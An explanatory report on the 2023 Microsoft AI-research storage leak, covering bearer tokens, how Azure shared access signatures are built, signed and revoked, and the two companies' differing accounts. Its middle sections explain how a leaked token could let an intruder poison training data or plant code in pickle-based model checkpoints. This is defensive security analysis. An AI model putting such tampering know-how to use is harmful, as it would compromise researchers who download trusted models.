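# Over-permissive access tokens and AI research storage: the 2023 Microsoft leak and related cases

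## What bearer tokens are and what AI teams store behind them

In June 2023, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a download link in one of Microsoft's public code repositories that gave access to an entire storage account containing 38 terabytes of private data. Microsoft's AI researchers had posted the link only to share some image-recognition models. The link contained an access token, a string of characters that Microsoft's cloud service Azure accepted from anyone who had the link. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the token also let its holder overwrite and delete files.

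An access token is a piece of data that a person or program presents to an online service instead of a username and password. Cloud services issue many tokens, mostly so that software can fetch files without a person operating it.

### Authentication and authorization

A service that controls access to files has to establish who is asking (authentication) and what that person or program may do (authorization). Passwords, fingerprints and codes sent to a phone are used for authentication. Authorization requires a record of permissions. Tokens can carry information for both steps (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*).

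Azure's standard authorization method is role-based access control, in which an administrator grants access by creating a role assignment. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?*, a role assignment consists of a security principal, a role definition and a scope. The principal is a user, group, application or service identified in the system. The role definition lists actions, such as reading or deleting files, and the scope is the set of resources on which the principal may take them. When a principal requests a file, Azure gathers the role assignments that cover the file, blocks the request if an explicit denial applies, and otherwise checks whether any of the principal's roles includes the action. An administrator ends the access by removing the assignment.

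### Bearer tokens

A bearer token works for whoever holds it, with no further proof of identity. The term comes from OAuth, a set of internet standards that lets people give an application access to their files on another service without sharing their password. If the owner approves, an authorization server issues the application a token, which the application presents to the server that holds the files. RFC 6750 (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that every holder can use "in any way that any other party in possession of it can". The holder does not have to prove control of a cryptographic key or anything else.

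The standard's main security advice is therefore to keep the token from leaking. Jones and Hardt also advised against putting bearer tokens in page addresses, because browsers keep addresses in their history and web servers write them to logs. The token in Microsoft's link was a shared access signature (SAS), a signed string that Azure users add to a storage address. It is not an OAuth token, but it fits the definition of a bearer token, and it is part of the address, where the OAuth standard advises against putting one.

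According to IT Brew's *How vendors are responding to token theft* (2025), identity-management vendors increasingly tie a session token to the user's device so that a thief who copies the token cannot use it elsewhere, and Google and Microsoft have both added such features. This works for an employee with a registered laptop but does little for a link published for strangers, because the owner does not know whose devices to tie it to.

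If a researcher wants to share training data stored in one container (Azure's term for a folder-like group of files), an administrator can assign a colleague a role that permits reading in that container. The colleague signs in under her own name, Azure checks the assignment, and the container's access page lists her along with everyone else who has a role. Administrators can remove someone's access on the same page, as Microsoft's *What is Azure RBAC?* explains. When the colleague leaves the team, an administrator can delete her assignment without affecting anyone else's access.

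The researcher could instead send her a link containing a token. She clicks it and the download starts, with no sign-in. If she forwards the link to a student, or pastes it into a script and uploads the script to GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, the student or anyone who reads the script gets the same access she has. Azure cannot tell them apart, and using the link does not add any of them to the access page. Wiz noted that in Microsoft's case, the storage account would still have looked completely private to someone inspecting it. Microsoft's *Initial Access*, part of its catalogue of attacks on cloud storage, has separate entries for a valid SAS token and an authorized principal's account.

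The contrast is a little less sharp than the example suggests, because a person with a role also holds a token. Azure issues it after sign-in, and the person's software attaches it to each request. A thief who copied it might well be able to use it for a while. But the token identifies a principal, and Azure looks up that principal's role assignments when each request arrives, so an administrator can still change what the token allows by changing those assignments. A shared link of the kind Microsoft's researchers posted contains the permissions in the string itself.

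### Scope, permissions, lifetime and revocation

The damage a leaked token can do depends on its scope, its permissions, its lifetime, and whether the owner can link it to a person and revoke it without revoking others.

Tokens, like roles, have a scope. An SAS can cover one file, one container or the whole storage account, which is the Azure unit that holds a team's containers. After the leak, Microsoft (2023) advised using the smallest scope the recipient needs, such as a single file. A storage account can hold an unlimited number of containers, according to Microsoft's *Inside the attack chain* (2025), so account-wide scope is hard to judge when sharing a token. An account-wide token issued while the account contains only public models will also open whatever the team puts there later.

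The permissions that matter most in storage are read, list, write and delete. Reading means downloading a file, and listing means seeing which files exist. Someone who can read but not list has to know or guess a file's name, while someone who can do both can copy everything in scope. Publishing a model for download requires read permission and perhaps list, but never write or delete.

Official advice on token lifetime has barely changed since 2012, when Jones and Hardt recommended that bearer tokens last an hour or less so that a leaked one soon becomes useless. Microsoft gave the same figure for every SAS link in 2023. In September 2026 the US standards agency NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued final guidance on protecting tokens, which also sets a one-hour maximum for access and identity tokens (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*).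 The guidance is voluntary, and Pogorelec explains that it deals mainly with tokens that the issuer signs with one key and the recipient checks with another. The type of SAS in Microsoft's link falls outside that main scope because Azure checks it with the same secret key that signed it.

Wiz reported from its scans that, in practice, organizations often use SAS tokens with very long or even infinite lifetimes, though Wiz sells scanning tools and gave no count. Carelessness probably explains only part of this. A link that expires after an hour is useless in a public repository's instructions, which people may follow years later. Microsoft says recipients should request a new link whenever they need one, but that requires someone to build and run a service that issues links, which a small research team may not want to do.

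After a leak, the owner needs to find out whose token it was and revoke it, which means making it stop working before it expires. Whether this is possible depends on how the service checks tokens. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), an early draft of the NIST guidance, distinguishes two designs. In a stateful system, a central server keeps a record of each session and applications check that record, so an administrator can end access by changing it. In a stateless system, the token carries all the necessary information, so the server that receives it can check it without contacting another system. Stateless systems cope better with large volumes of automated requests but provide less ability to revoke tokens.

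The SAS token in Microsoft's link was stateless, which made it especially hard to revoke and track. Wiz found no way to revoke a single token of that type. The owner has to replace the storage account's key, which also disables every other token that depends on it. According to Microsoft's *Create SAS token*, the owner also can't easily tell whether valid tokens are in circulation until somebody uses one. Other services keep a list of the tokens they have issued and the user who created each, which makes it possible to revoke one token without affecting the rest. But the list identifies only the token's creator, who may not be the person using it now.

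### What AI teams store

Cloud storage holds the largest files. Microsoft's examples of what is stored in Azure include checkpoints and model files, datasets for analysis, training sets for machine learning, and backups of company computers and databases. A checkpoint is a saved file of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the final checkpoint and the code to run it effectively has the model.

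Teams also keep models and datasets on model hubs, the best known being Hugging Face. Users can publish their files or keep them private, and a token for a private repository may give access to an unreleased model. Experiment trackers such as Weights & Biases record the settings of each training run, the error at each stage, and sometimes samples of the model's output. They can also store data and model files. Even without the weights, a competitor with the logs of a few hundred runs would learn what a team had tried and which attempts had failed.

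Code often contains credentials for other systems. Microsoft warns that attackers look for storage keys and SAS tokens in source code repositories and configuration files, including old versions. Deleting a token from a script removes it only from the current version, so anyone who can read the repository's history can still find it. The contents of backups are harder to predict because nobody chooses them file by file. The storage account that Microsoft exposed contained backups of two employees' workstations, including passwords and private keys, so a token for storage could lead to credentials for other systems.

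Researchers share this material by link largely because the alternatives are awkward. Datasets and checkpoints are too big to email. The recipients are often outside the organization, and roles can only be assigned to users or other identities the organization's system recognizes, which excludes casual readers of a public repository. Wiz put some of the blame on the amount of internal and external data AI researchers collect and share, because each act of sharing is another chance to include too much.

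Scripts raise a related difficulty because a training job on a rented machine may need its data in the middle of the night, when nobody is there to type a password. Galluzzo and Regenscheid acknowledge that a fresh sign-in is not always practical when a service account downloads data automatically, and they suggest other checks, such as whether the machine is registered and whether the request comes from an approved network. Pasting a long-lived token into the script takes a few seconds and works immediately. AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks on its own, also increasingly use signed tokens to reach systems and data. Mascellino writes that the final NIST guidance covers those tokens, but that guidelines still in preparation will address the wider risks of giving agents access.

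### The harm of reading and the harm of writing

Anyone who finds a leaked token with read permission can steal models and data and read any private messages or records in the files. The owner still has the originals, so nothing appears to be missing. There may also be no detailed record of the copying, because Azure customers have to turn on the relevant logs separately for each storage account and, as Wiz points out, pay extra for them. Revoking the token prevents further downloads but doesn't remove copies that strangers already have.

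Write and delete permissions allow more visible damage. Microsoft lists mass deletion, overwriting files with empty content, and encrypting data so the owner cannot use it. Owners can recover from some of this if they have turned on the Azure features that keep deleted files and earlier versions.

Small alterations may be worse for an AI team than large ones, because they can go unnoticed. An attacker could add mislabeled or malicious examples to a training set, a technique called data poisoning, so that a model trained on it makes wrong predictions. An attacker could also replace a model file. The models in Microsoft's repository were in a format based on pickle, Python's method for saving objects, which can run code when someone loads the file. Wiz argued that an intruder could have planted malicious code in every model in the account and so infected the computers of people who downloaded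 them. The main victims would have been outside researchers who trusted Microsoft's repository. Wiz did not report finding any altered files.

Permission to write files can also help an intruder gain further access. Azure customers can set up programs that run whenever a new file arrives in a container, and such a program may have much broader permissions than the token used to upload the file. Microsoft's article mostly describes techniques attackers may use and gives no figures for how often they have used them.

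### Secret scanning and attack graphs

Secret scanning automatically searches code and files for strings that look like credentials. GitHub scans changes to public code this way, and Microsoft supplies it with a check for SAS links.

An attack graph maps the steps an intruder could take from a starting point to a target. Its nodes typically include users, machines and storage accounts, and its edges are the permissions or weaknesses that lead from one to the next. Defenders use these graphs to decide what to fix first. Attackers look for the same paths, and Microsoft reports that they extensively use AzureHound, a tool that helps find routes to higher privileges in Azure. A graph that contains only principals and their role assignments has no node for a link that works for anyone.

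## The Microsoft leak, 2020 to 2023

Microsoft's link was in the download instructions of robust-models-transfer, a GitHub repository that accompanied the 2020 paper *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* The paper, by Salman, Ilyas and colleagues at Microsoft Research and MIT, investigated which image-recognition models make the best starting point for new tasks.

Training an image model from scratch takes many labeled pictures and a lot of computing, so people often start from a model already trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and adapt it to their own pictures. Earlier work suggested choosing the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy. Salman and colleagues tried adversarially robust models, which keep giving the same answer when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. These models scored lower on ImageNet but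 matched or beat ordinary ones on 12 other classification tasks. In one test, the researchers kept the model fixed and trained only a final layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy was 95.5% with a robust model and 81.3% with an ordinary one.

The authors trained more than 60 models for the paper and released all of them. Microsoft also advertised the release in a blog post, *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning*. The link only needed to let people download those model files.

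### Timeline

According to Wiz, the token first appeared in the repository on July 20, 2020. Microsoft Research's page for the paper by Salman and colleagues dates the repository's release to July 21, so the token was already there when the repository was released. The token was due to expire on October 5, 2021, a little over 14 months after it first appeared.

On October 6, 2021, the day after that date, someone replaced the token with one set to expire on October 6, 2051. This required a new token because the signature protects the expiry date, so editing the date in the link would not have worked. Microsoft now recommends a lifetime of one hour, rather than 30 years. Neither company has explained the change. The most likely reason is that the download had stopped working and the team did not want that to happen again.

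Wiz found the link while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage and reported it to Microsoft on June 22, 2023. Two days later, Microsoft invalidated the token and blocked all outside access to the storage account. By then, a working token had been public for about 1,069 days, except possibly for some hours around the renewal. The token would otherwise have remained valid for about another 28 years and three months.

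The figure of 1,069 days is based on the assumption that both versions of the token opened the same files. Wiz examined the second version. Its head of research, Shir Tamari, said that the overly permissive token had been public for three years, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft AI researchers mistakenly expose 38 TB of data*. This implies that the first version was just as broad, but nobody has published its scope or permissions. If the first version was narrower, the private files were exposed for 626 days.

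The repository kept the dead link until July 7, 2023, when Microsoft replaced it. The commit history of Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023) shows that on the same day a user called hadisalman, evidently the paper's first author, uploaded about 70 files to Hugging Face. The models had probably moved there from Azure. On August 16, Microsoft finished investigating the possible impact. Wiz and Microsoft (2023) both published their accounts on September 18, which was 88 days after Wiz reported the leak.

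### Contents of the storage account

Wiz counted 38 terabytes of private data in addition to the public models. It described only a small part of this in detail, mainly the backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, keys and over 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees on Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. Microsoft said that the two employees had since left the company and that the messages were their conversations with colleagues. Wiz's and Microsoft's descriptions are consistent if the 359 were everyone who had written in the chats saved on those two computers.

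Wiz's researchers told The Stack, a technology news site, that they had scanned only a small portion of the data. They found personal passwords and credentials for Git, Teams, Azure, Docker and Slack. They also found private SSH keys, which people use to log in to other machines, private GPG keys for encryption, and Azure storage account keys. An account key gives full access to a storage account, so anyone who found these keys may have been able to open other storage accounts. The full number of exposed credentials is unknown.

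Most of the 38 terabytes is also unaccounted for. The Record's headline, *Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data from employee workstations*, attributes all of it to the two computers, but neither Microsoft nor Wiz said that, and two workstation backups would rarely come to more than a few terabytes. Wiz published a screenshot of the account's containers but no inventory of their contents. A research team's storage would normally be full of datasets and checkpoints, some of which may have been unreleased, but neither company has said so.

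### Why public and private files were together

The screenshot gives the account's name as robustnessws4285631339. The name may explain how models meant for the public ended up next to private files.

Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's service for running training jobs, organizes a team's work into workspaces. Azure automatically creates a storage account for each new workspace, according to Microsoft's *az ml datastore*. *Azure Data Scientist Associate Certification Guide* (Botsikas and Hlobil, 2021) gives an example in which the storage account for a workspace named packt-learning-mlw was named packtlearningm followed by a random number. Azure limits these names to 24 characters, all lowercase letters or digits. That would explain why the hyphens and the final "lw" are missing, since 14 letters leave room for exactly ten digits.

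The exposed account's name consists of 12 letters and ten digits. Automatic creation for a workspace called robustness-ws, with "ws" short for workspace, would have produced a name of this form. This evidence is circumstantial, since a person could have typed the digits and "ws" could also stand for workstation, which would fit the backups. Automatic creation still seems more likely, because few people would choose a random-looking ten-digit ending.

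If so, that would explain the mixture of files. A workspace's default storage receives the logs and outputs of training jobs, and Microsoft says it also holds data uploads and code snapshots. A team that trained dozens of models this way would have found the finished checkpoints there, alongside its other files. Sharing them from the same account meant the team did not have to copy them to a separate one. The account key would also have been available, because a workspace uses shared-key access to its default storage unless someone disables it.

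Azure Machine Learning does not back up employees' computers, so it does not explain why the account contained workstation backups. The two employees may have used the account as spare storage.

### The risk of altered models

Because the token allowed overwriting, Wiz warned that attackers could plant malicious code in the model files. Wiz described the files as pickle-based checkpoints produced by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, but it seems to have named the wrong software.

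The models almost certainly came from PyTorch, TensorFlow's main rival. Salman and colleagues took their model designs from Torchvision, PyTorch's collection of image models. They also used robustness, a PyTorch library with a function that loads checkpoint files as PyTorch models. The files that Salman later uploaded to Hugging Face end in .ckpt, which may have misled Wiz, but the ending is a common abbreviation of "checkpoint" and does not identify the library.

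The correction strengthens Wiz's warning. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* says that pickle is the default format for PyTorch weights and recommends loading models from TensorFlow formats as one way to avoid the danger.

A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, such as a saved model. Some of these instructions import and call functions, including functions that can run commands on the computer. An intruder with Microsoft's token could have downloaded a checkpoint, added a few such instructions, and uploaded it again under the same name. The next researcher to follow the repository's directions would have downloaded the altered file and loaded it with a script, which would have run the intruder's code with that researcher's permissions. The model could still have worked normally, because the attack does not require any change to the weights. The altered file would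 not have appeared in GitHub's history, since the repository contained only a link to the files.

Wiz's claim that such an attack would have infected every user who trusted the repository is too strong. People who had downloaded the models before the change would have had clean copies. PyTorch also has a restricted loading mode that rejects a file if it calls for anything outside an approved list, but this protects only users whose software uses that mode. The number of people who downloaded the models during the three years is not public.

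Someone has tried the method on Hugging Face, where the security company ReversingLabs found two models that contained malicious code in a compressed pickle format. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged them as unsafe. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the technique than a real attack. Trend Micro investigated a similar risk in ordinary software. Over-permissive SAS tokens could have let outsiders replace releases of PC Manager, a Microsoft utility for Windows.

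Loading an untrusted checkpoint is still dangerous. In July 2026 a flaw in PyTorch Image Models, a library for the same kind of model, allowed a malicious checkpoint to run code on the computer of anyone who opened it, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026). The maintainers have fixed the flaw.

Scanners have since improved. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a tool that checks a file's imports against a list of harmless ones. The company makes the tool and drew up the list from 3,000 pickle files in popular Hugging Face repositories. In the company's test, the scanner caught every malicious file and correctly passed 99% of the safe ones. Trail of Bits had made the malicious files by inserting harmful code into clean models, as an intruder in Microsoft's account might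 have done. The test did not include anyone trying to get around the approved list, which a determined attacker could study first.

### The alert Microsoft dismissed

Microsoft scans the complete history of all public repositories that belong to it or its affiliates. In its September 2023 post, the company acknowledged that this scan had detected the exact link Wiz reported, but the finding had been marked as a false positive. Microsoft said it had fixed the root cause but did not describe it, so it is unclear whether a person or a program made the mistake.

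The date of the detection is not public either. An alert in 2020 could have ended the exposure within days, while one in June 2023 would have made almost no difference.

One plausible reason for the mistake is that the link looked intentional. It appeared in public download instructions, where a reviewer would expect a working link to models. To notice the problem, a reviewer would have had to check how much else the token gave access to, what actions it allowed and how long it remained valid.

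GitHub's separate check for SAS links probably did not flag this one. At the time, it flagged links that pointed to sensitive content, such as virtual hard disks and private keys, and this link pointed to image models. The same token also gave access to backups containing private keys, but a detector that checked only the link's destination would have missed them. Microsoft has since extended the detector to any SAS token that grants excessive privileges or lasts too long.

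### Wiz's account and Microsoft's

The companies coordinated their publication and agree on the main dates, but they describe the cause and the danger differently.

| | Wiz | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The use of account SAS tokens for sharing | An employee's overly permissive token |
| The SAS feature | Unsafe for sharing outside the organization, because account SAS tokens are hard to track and can last indefinitely | No vulnerability, but Microsoft is making improvements |
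| Passwords and keys | Found in the workstation backups | Not mentioned |
| Other internal services | Backups held passwords to Microsoft services | Not at risk |
| Customers | Not discussed | No customer data exposed and no action needed |

Microsoft and Wiz disagree about the cause, partly over what counts as a vulnerability. The term usually means a flaw that lets someone do what a system is supposed to prevent. Azure received a valid token and granted the permissions written in it, so Microsoft is right that the feature worked as designed. Wiz objects to the design because administrators cannot see that an account SAS exists or revoke it individually. Microsoft concedes part of this in its guidance, which The Stack quotes as saying "it's not possible to audit the generation of SAS tokens".

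Microsoft's security staff knew that such tokens were attractive to intruders. On September 7, 2023, eleven days before the disclosure, they warned in a blog post that attackers may create powerful, long-lived SAS tokens to keep their access to a storage account, as quoted in TechRepublic's *White Hat Hackers Discover Microsoft Leak of 38TB of Internal Data*. (TechRepublic also states that SAS tokens don't expire, which is wrong, as the first version of this one shows.)

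Each company has a commercial interest in its explanation. Wiz sells software that finds SAS tokens, and Microsoft sells the storage service. The 2021 renewal lends some support to both explanations, because someone at Microsoft chose a 30-year lifetime when a shorter one was available, and Azure set no limit that would have stopped them.

Microsoft's statement that a researcher "inadvertently included" the token in the address is harder to accept as written. The account was private, so the download link could not have worked without a token, and somebody replaced the token when it expired. The researchers evidently meant to publish a token but probably did not realize how much access it gave.

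Microsoft and Wiz differ most sharply on the passwords and keys. Microsoft said that the leak put no other internal service at risk, yet Wiz found credentials for several services in a small sample. Both statements could be true if none of those credentials still worked. The backups belonged to former employees, and companies normally disable accounts when employees leave. The services may also have required a second proof of identity, or accepted connections only from Microsoft's network.

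These explanations are incomplete. A storage account key does not belong to a person, so it keeps working after an employee leaves unless somebody replaces it. Microsoft has not said when the two employees left. If they were still working there for part of the three years, some of their passwords may have been valid while the link was public. Wiz did not report testing any of the credentials, so it has not shown that they worked. Microsoft may have checked each one and found it useless, but it has published no such check. The available evidence supports only the statement that nobody has reported a break-in to another service through this leak, a narrower claim than Microsoft made.

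### Whether anyone else used the token

When TechTarget asked whether anyone besides Wiz had taken data, a Microsoft spokesperson replied that the company's investigation "did not identify any other unintended access". The strength of this finding depends on what records Microsoft had, which the company has not described.

If nobody had turned on detailed logs for the account, Microsoft would have had only Azure's summary figures on requests, which go back up to 93 days, according to Wiz. On the day Microsoft invalidated the token, those figures would have reached back to late March 2023 and covered less than 9% of the exposure. Everyone who downloaded the models used the same token that an intruder would have used, so investigators could not have separated the two groups by counting requests made with SAS tokens. They would have needed to know which files people had opened. The summary figures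 would probably have revealed an attempt to copy all 38 terabytes, but not the copying of a few small files containing passwords.

Tamari told TechTarget that practically anyone could have found and exploited the link. Doing so required little skill. According to Trend Micro, someone with a storage account's address and a SAS token can use Microsoft's Azure Storage Explorer or AzCopy to check whether the token permits reading, writing, deleting and listing. But a typical visitor to the repository wanted a model and had no reason to explore the rest of the account. Strangers had a long time to exploit the link, but there is no public evidence that any did.

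Outsiders may learn less about similar leaks in future. Microsoft told Trend Micro that using a token to access other people's data breaks the rules of its Azure bounty program, which pays researchers for reporting security problems. Researchers can still report a suspicious token without opening the storage behind it. The rule protects the data, but the public knows about the 38 terabytes, the 359 employees and the credentials only because Wiz looked inside.

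It is also unclear whether anyone checked the models for tampering. Neither company has reported comparing the files in the account with the originals from 2020. If the copies that went to Hugging Face in July 2023 came from the exposed account, they would have included any altered files. Hugging Face displays the imports in each pickle file, so a suspicious addition might be visible there.

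## How an Azure shared access signature grants access

A shared access signature consists of a readable list of what the holder may do and a signature that only someone with a secret key can calculate from that list. If the signature is correct, Azure grants what the list allows. This design leads to Wiz's main complaints, that administrators cannot see these tokens or revoke just one.

Azure offers three types of SAS, according to Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature*. An account SAS can cover a whole storage account. A service SAS covers a resource within one storage service, such as a single container or file. A user delegation SAS also covers a container or file, but depends on a named user's permissions. The link in the Microsoft leak contained an account SAS.

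### The fields of an account SAS

Suppose a researcher keeps her team's files in a storage account called labmodels and wants strangers to be able to download some of the models. She creates an account SAS and adds it, after a question mark, to the address of a model file. The token might look like this, with the signature left out:

```
sv=2022-11-02&ss=b&srt=sco&sp=rwdl
&st=2026-12-01T09:00:00Z&se=2056-12-01T09:00:00Z
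&spr=https&sig=...
```

Microsoft's *Create an account SAS* defines the fields as follows.

| Field | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sv (version) | 2022-11-02 | The version of Azure's signing rules |
| ss (services) | b | Blob Storage, which holds ordinary files; other letters add message queues, tables and shared network drives |
| srt (resource types) | sco | The service as a whole, its containers, and the objects (files) in them |
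| sp (permissions) | rwdl | Read, write, delete and list |
| st (start) | December 1, 2026 | When the token begins to work; optional |
| se (expiry) | December 1, 2056 | When it stops working; required |
| spr (protocol) | https | Encrypted connections only; without this field, Azure also accepts unencrypted ones |
| sig (signature) | 44 characters | The result of the calculation described below |

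None of these fields contains the name of a container or file. The researcher does not sign the path in the address, so anyone who has the link can change the path and use the same token, as Microsoft points out. That is how a link to image-recognition models could also give access to workstation backups. No choice of settings lets the researcher limit an account SAS to one container. For that she needs a service SAS, whose signed text includes the name of the container or file.

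She could still have made the token much less useful to an intruder. Each operation requires a specific resource type and permission. Listing the containers requires "s" and "l", listing the files in a container requires "c" and "l", and downloading a file requires "o" and "r". If she had chosen only "o" and "r", strangers could have downloaded any file in the account, but they would have needed its exact name. Wiz's screenshot of the exposed account's containers suggests that the leaked token allowed listing at the service level.

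Overwriting a file requires the write permission. The create permission lets someone upload new files but not replace existing ones, which is enough for a colleague who only contributes data.

An optional field restricts the token to a range of IP addresses. It doesn't help with a link meant for the general public. It can also block a training machine in the same Azure region as the storage, which is a likely setup for AI teams. The machine's requests travel over a private address, so Azure rejects them if the token lists its public address.

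### Signing the token

To sign the token, the researcher's software writes the fields in a fixed order, one per line, after the name of the storage account. For the invented token, the text is:

```
labmodels
rwdl
b
sco
2026-12-01T09:00:00Z
2056-12-01T09:00:00Z

https
2022-11-02

```

The two blank lines stand for the range of internet addresses and an encryption setting, neither of which she specified.

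The software then applies a calculation called HMAC-SHA256 to this text, using the storage account's key. SHA-256 is a hash function. It turns a text of any length into 256 bits, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different result. Anyone can calculate a plain hash, so it would not prove that the key's owner approved the text. HMAC solves this by mixing in the key. For the 64-byte keys that Azure uses, the formula is:

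```
HMAC(K, m) = H( (K ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m ) )
```

Here m is the text, K is the account key and H is SHA-256. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit (exclusive or), ‖ joins them end to end, and ipad and opad are two fixed strings. The inner hash covers the key and the text, and the outer hash covers the key and the inner result. With only the inner hash, someone who knew the result for one text could calculate a valid result for a longer text without knowing the key.

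Finally, the software writes the 256 bits as 44 ordinary characters and puts them in the signature field.

### Azure's check

When a request arrives, Azure takes the fields from the address, assembles the same text and repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. It has to do this because HMAC uses the same secret key for signing and checking. If the result matches the signature, someone with the account key signed exactly those fields.

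Azure must also check that the current time is between the token's start and expiry times, that the connection uses a permitted protocol and comes from a permitted address, and that the token's resource types and permissions cover the requested operation. If the token is invalid, Azure refuses the request with error code 403, as Microsoft's *SAS tokens for your storage containers* explains.

The token is stateless, so Azure does not look it up in a database. Azure also cannot identify who signed an account SAS from the token, because any person or program with the account key would produce the same signature for the same fields.

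### Why administrators cannot see the tokens

When someone creates an account SAS in Azure's web portal, the browser downloads the account key and signs the token on the user's computer, according to Wiz. A short script that has the key can do the same without contacting Azure. Azure therefore can't log the token's creation or show administrators that the token exists.

Microsoft's current instructions still require the software that creates an account SAS to have the account key. Despite its name, Azure's List Account SAS operation creates a new token and does not list existing ones. Microsoft's *Storage Accounts* shows that the operation's inputs include a signing key and an expiry date.

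An administrator can limit who fetches the account key. But anyone who has fetched it once can save it and sign any number of tokens until someone replaces the key.

Turning off public access makes the account look private, but it blocks only requests without a credential. An SAS is a credential, so a request that includes one still gets through.

Azure automatically counts requests to each storage account, and owners can divide the counts by operation and type of credential, according to Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage monitoring data reference*. Account SAS and service SAS share one category, while user delegation SAS and anonymous requests each have their own. These counts could show that someone used an SAS to list containers, which isn't necessary for downloading a known model. If the same breakdown was available in 2023, Microsoft's investigators could have looked for such browsing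 in the last three months of the leak.

To learn which files someone opened, the owner needs the detailed logs, which are off by default. Each log entry records the time, the operation, the file's path and the caller's IP address. For a request made with an SAS, it also records which of the storage account's two keys signed the token, and a hash of the token.

An owner who finds a leaked token in public code can calculate its hash and search the log for every request made with that token. Nobody can reconstruct an unknown token from its hash. To find unknown tokens, Trend Micro suggests searching the logged addresses for the permissions field, which reveals tokens with write access if someone is using them. Even with logging on, a missing entry does not prove that no request was made, because Azure logs requests only on a "best-effort basis", according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage*.

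### Lifetime

In versions of the service before February 2012, Azure limited an SAS to one hour unless the owner linked it to a policy stored on the container, according to Microsoft's *Create a service SAS*. Microsoft then removed the limit, but now recommends a one-hour limit. The account SAS, introduced in 2015, has no built-in maximum duration.

Trend Micro says an account or service SAS can be valid for up to 9,999 years. That figure probably comes from 9999 being the last year that fits in a four-digit date, in which case the real limit would be just under 8,000 years.

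The second version of the leaked token was due to last 30 years. That is about 263,000 times the one hour that Microsoft recommends and about 1,565 times the seven-day maximum for a user delegation SAS.

The portal's default token lifetime is eight hours, according to Tenable's *4.5 Ensure that Shared Access Signature Tokens Expire Within an Hour*, part of a security checklist. If the default was the same in 2021 and the researchers used the portal, somebody chose to change the expiry date to 2051.

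Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* describes an optional maximum token lifetime that the owner of a storage account can set, so Wiz's 2023 statement that there was no upper limit now needs qualification. Azure subtracts a token's start time from its expiry time and compares the result with the maximum. By default, it still allows requests made with a longer-lived token and logs the violation if logging is on. The owner can choose to block such requests instead. In September 2023, Microsoft recommended the policy only as a way to detect long-lived tokens.

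Blocking should also stop tokens created before the policy existed, because Azure checks the token when a request arrives. A blocking policy would have disabled the 30-year token even if nobody knew about it. But the owner has to configure each storage account, and the one-hour recommendation is not always practical. Azure File Sync, a service that copies files between company servers and Azure, stops working properly if the maximum is less than three days.

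### Revocation

The only way to revoke an account SAS is to replace the account key used to sign it, a limitation that Microsoft's *Manage access with stored access policies* calls a "critical weakness". The new key produces a different signature for the same fields, so the old token fails Azure's check.

Replacing a storage account key invalidates only the SAS tokens signed with that key. Each account has two keys, and tokens signed with the other one continue to work, so Trend Micro's statement that replacing the key invalidates all the SAS tokens ever generated is too broad. The owner can switch the team's programs to the second key before replacing the first. Outside partners who hold tokens signed with the first key will still lose access, and the owner may not know whom to warn.

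Microsoft wrote after the leak that owners can revoke SAS access for a container without replacing account keys. This is true of a service SAS but not of an account SAS, the type its researchers had published.

### Service SAS with a stored access policy

The account key also signs a service SAS, but the creator can link the token to a stored access policy, a record on the container with a name, an expiry date and a set of permissions. The token can then contain the policy's name instead of dates and permissions, and Azure looks up the policy at each request. To revoke the token, the owner deletes the policy or changes its expiry to a date in the past. Tokens that do not refer to the policy are unaffected.

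A container can have at most five policies, according to Microsoft's *Define a stored access policy*. An owner with 20 outside partners would have to put several under the same policy and revoke their access together, or divide the files among more containers.

Microsoft warns that if someone deletes a policy and later creates another with the same name, the old tokens work again with whatever permissions the new policy grants. A team that deletes a policy called "partners" after a leak and recreates it a month later could reopen the container to everyone who kept the old link.

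Few people seem to know about the feature. Redgate, which makes database tools, wrote in a guide that Azure's portal could not create a token linked to a policy. Users had to install a separate program or write a command, and Redgate thought this was much of the reason the feature was neglected.

### User delegation SAS

A user delegation SAS is signed with a temporary key instead of the account key. To get the temporary key, the creator signs in through Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and requests one from Azure. According to Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS*, the key lasts at most seven days, and a token signed with it stops working when the key expires. The signed fields include the creator's ID.

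When someone uses the token, Azure allows only what both the token and its creator's current role assignments permit. If a researcher can only read one container, she cannot create a token that overwrites files or opens another container. If she leaves the team and an administrator removes her role, her tokens stop working. The owner can also revoke the signing key, which Microsoft describes as the quickest way to revoke a token. Either change may take a while to work because Azure caches keys and role assignments.

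A user delegation SAS cannot list the containers in a storage account. If Microsoft's repository had used such a token, visitors could not have seen what else the account held.

A standard user delegation SAS is a bearer token, and its logs identify the token's creator and an internet address, not the person who used the link. Wiz wrote that this type lets owners see both who created a token and who uses it, but only the part about the creator is right. A version that works only for one named Entra user has been in preview since February 2026, according to ellievail's *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity* (2026).

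| Type | Signing key | Maximum lifetime | Traceability | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account SAS | Account key | None built in | No record of creation; logs identify the key and the token, but no person | Replace the account key |
| Service SAS without a policy | Account key | None built in | Same as account SAS | Replace the account key |
| Service SAS with a stored access policy | Account key | None built in | The policy is visible on the container, but not the tokens that use it | Delete or change the policy |
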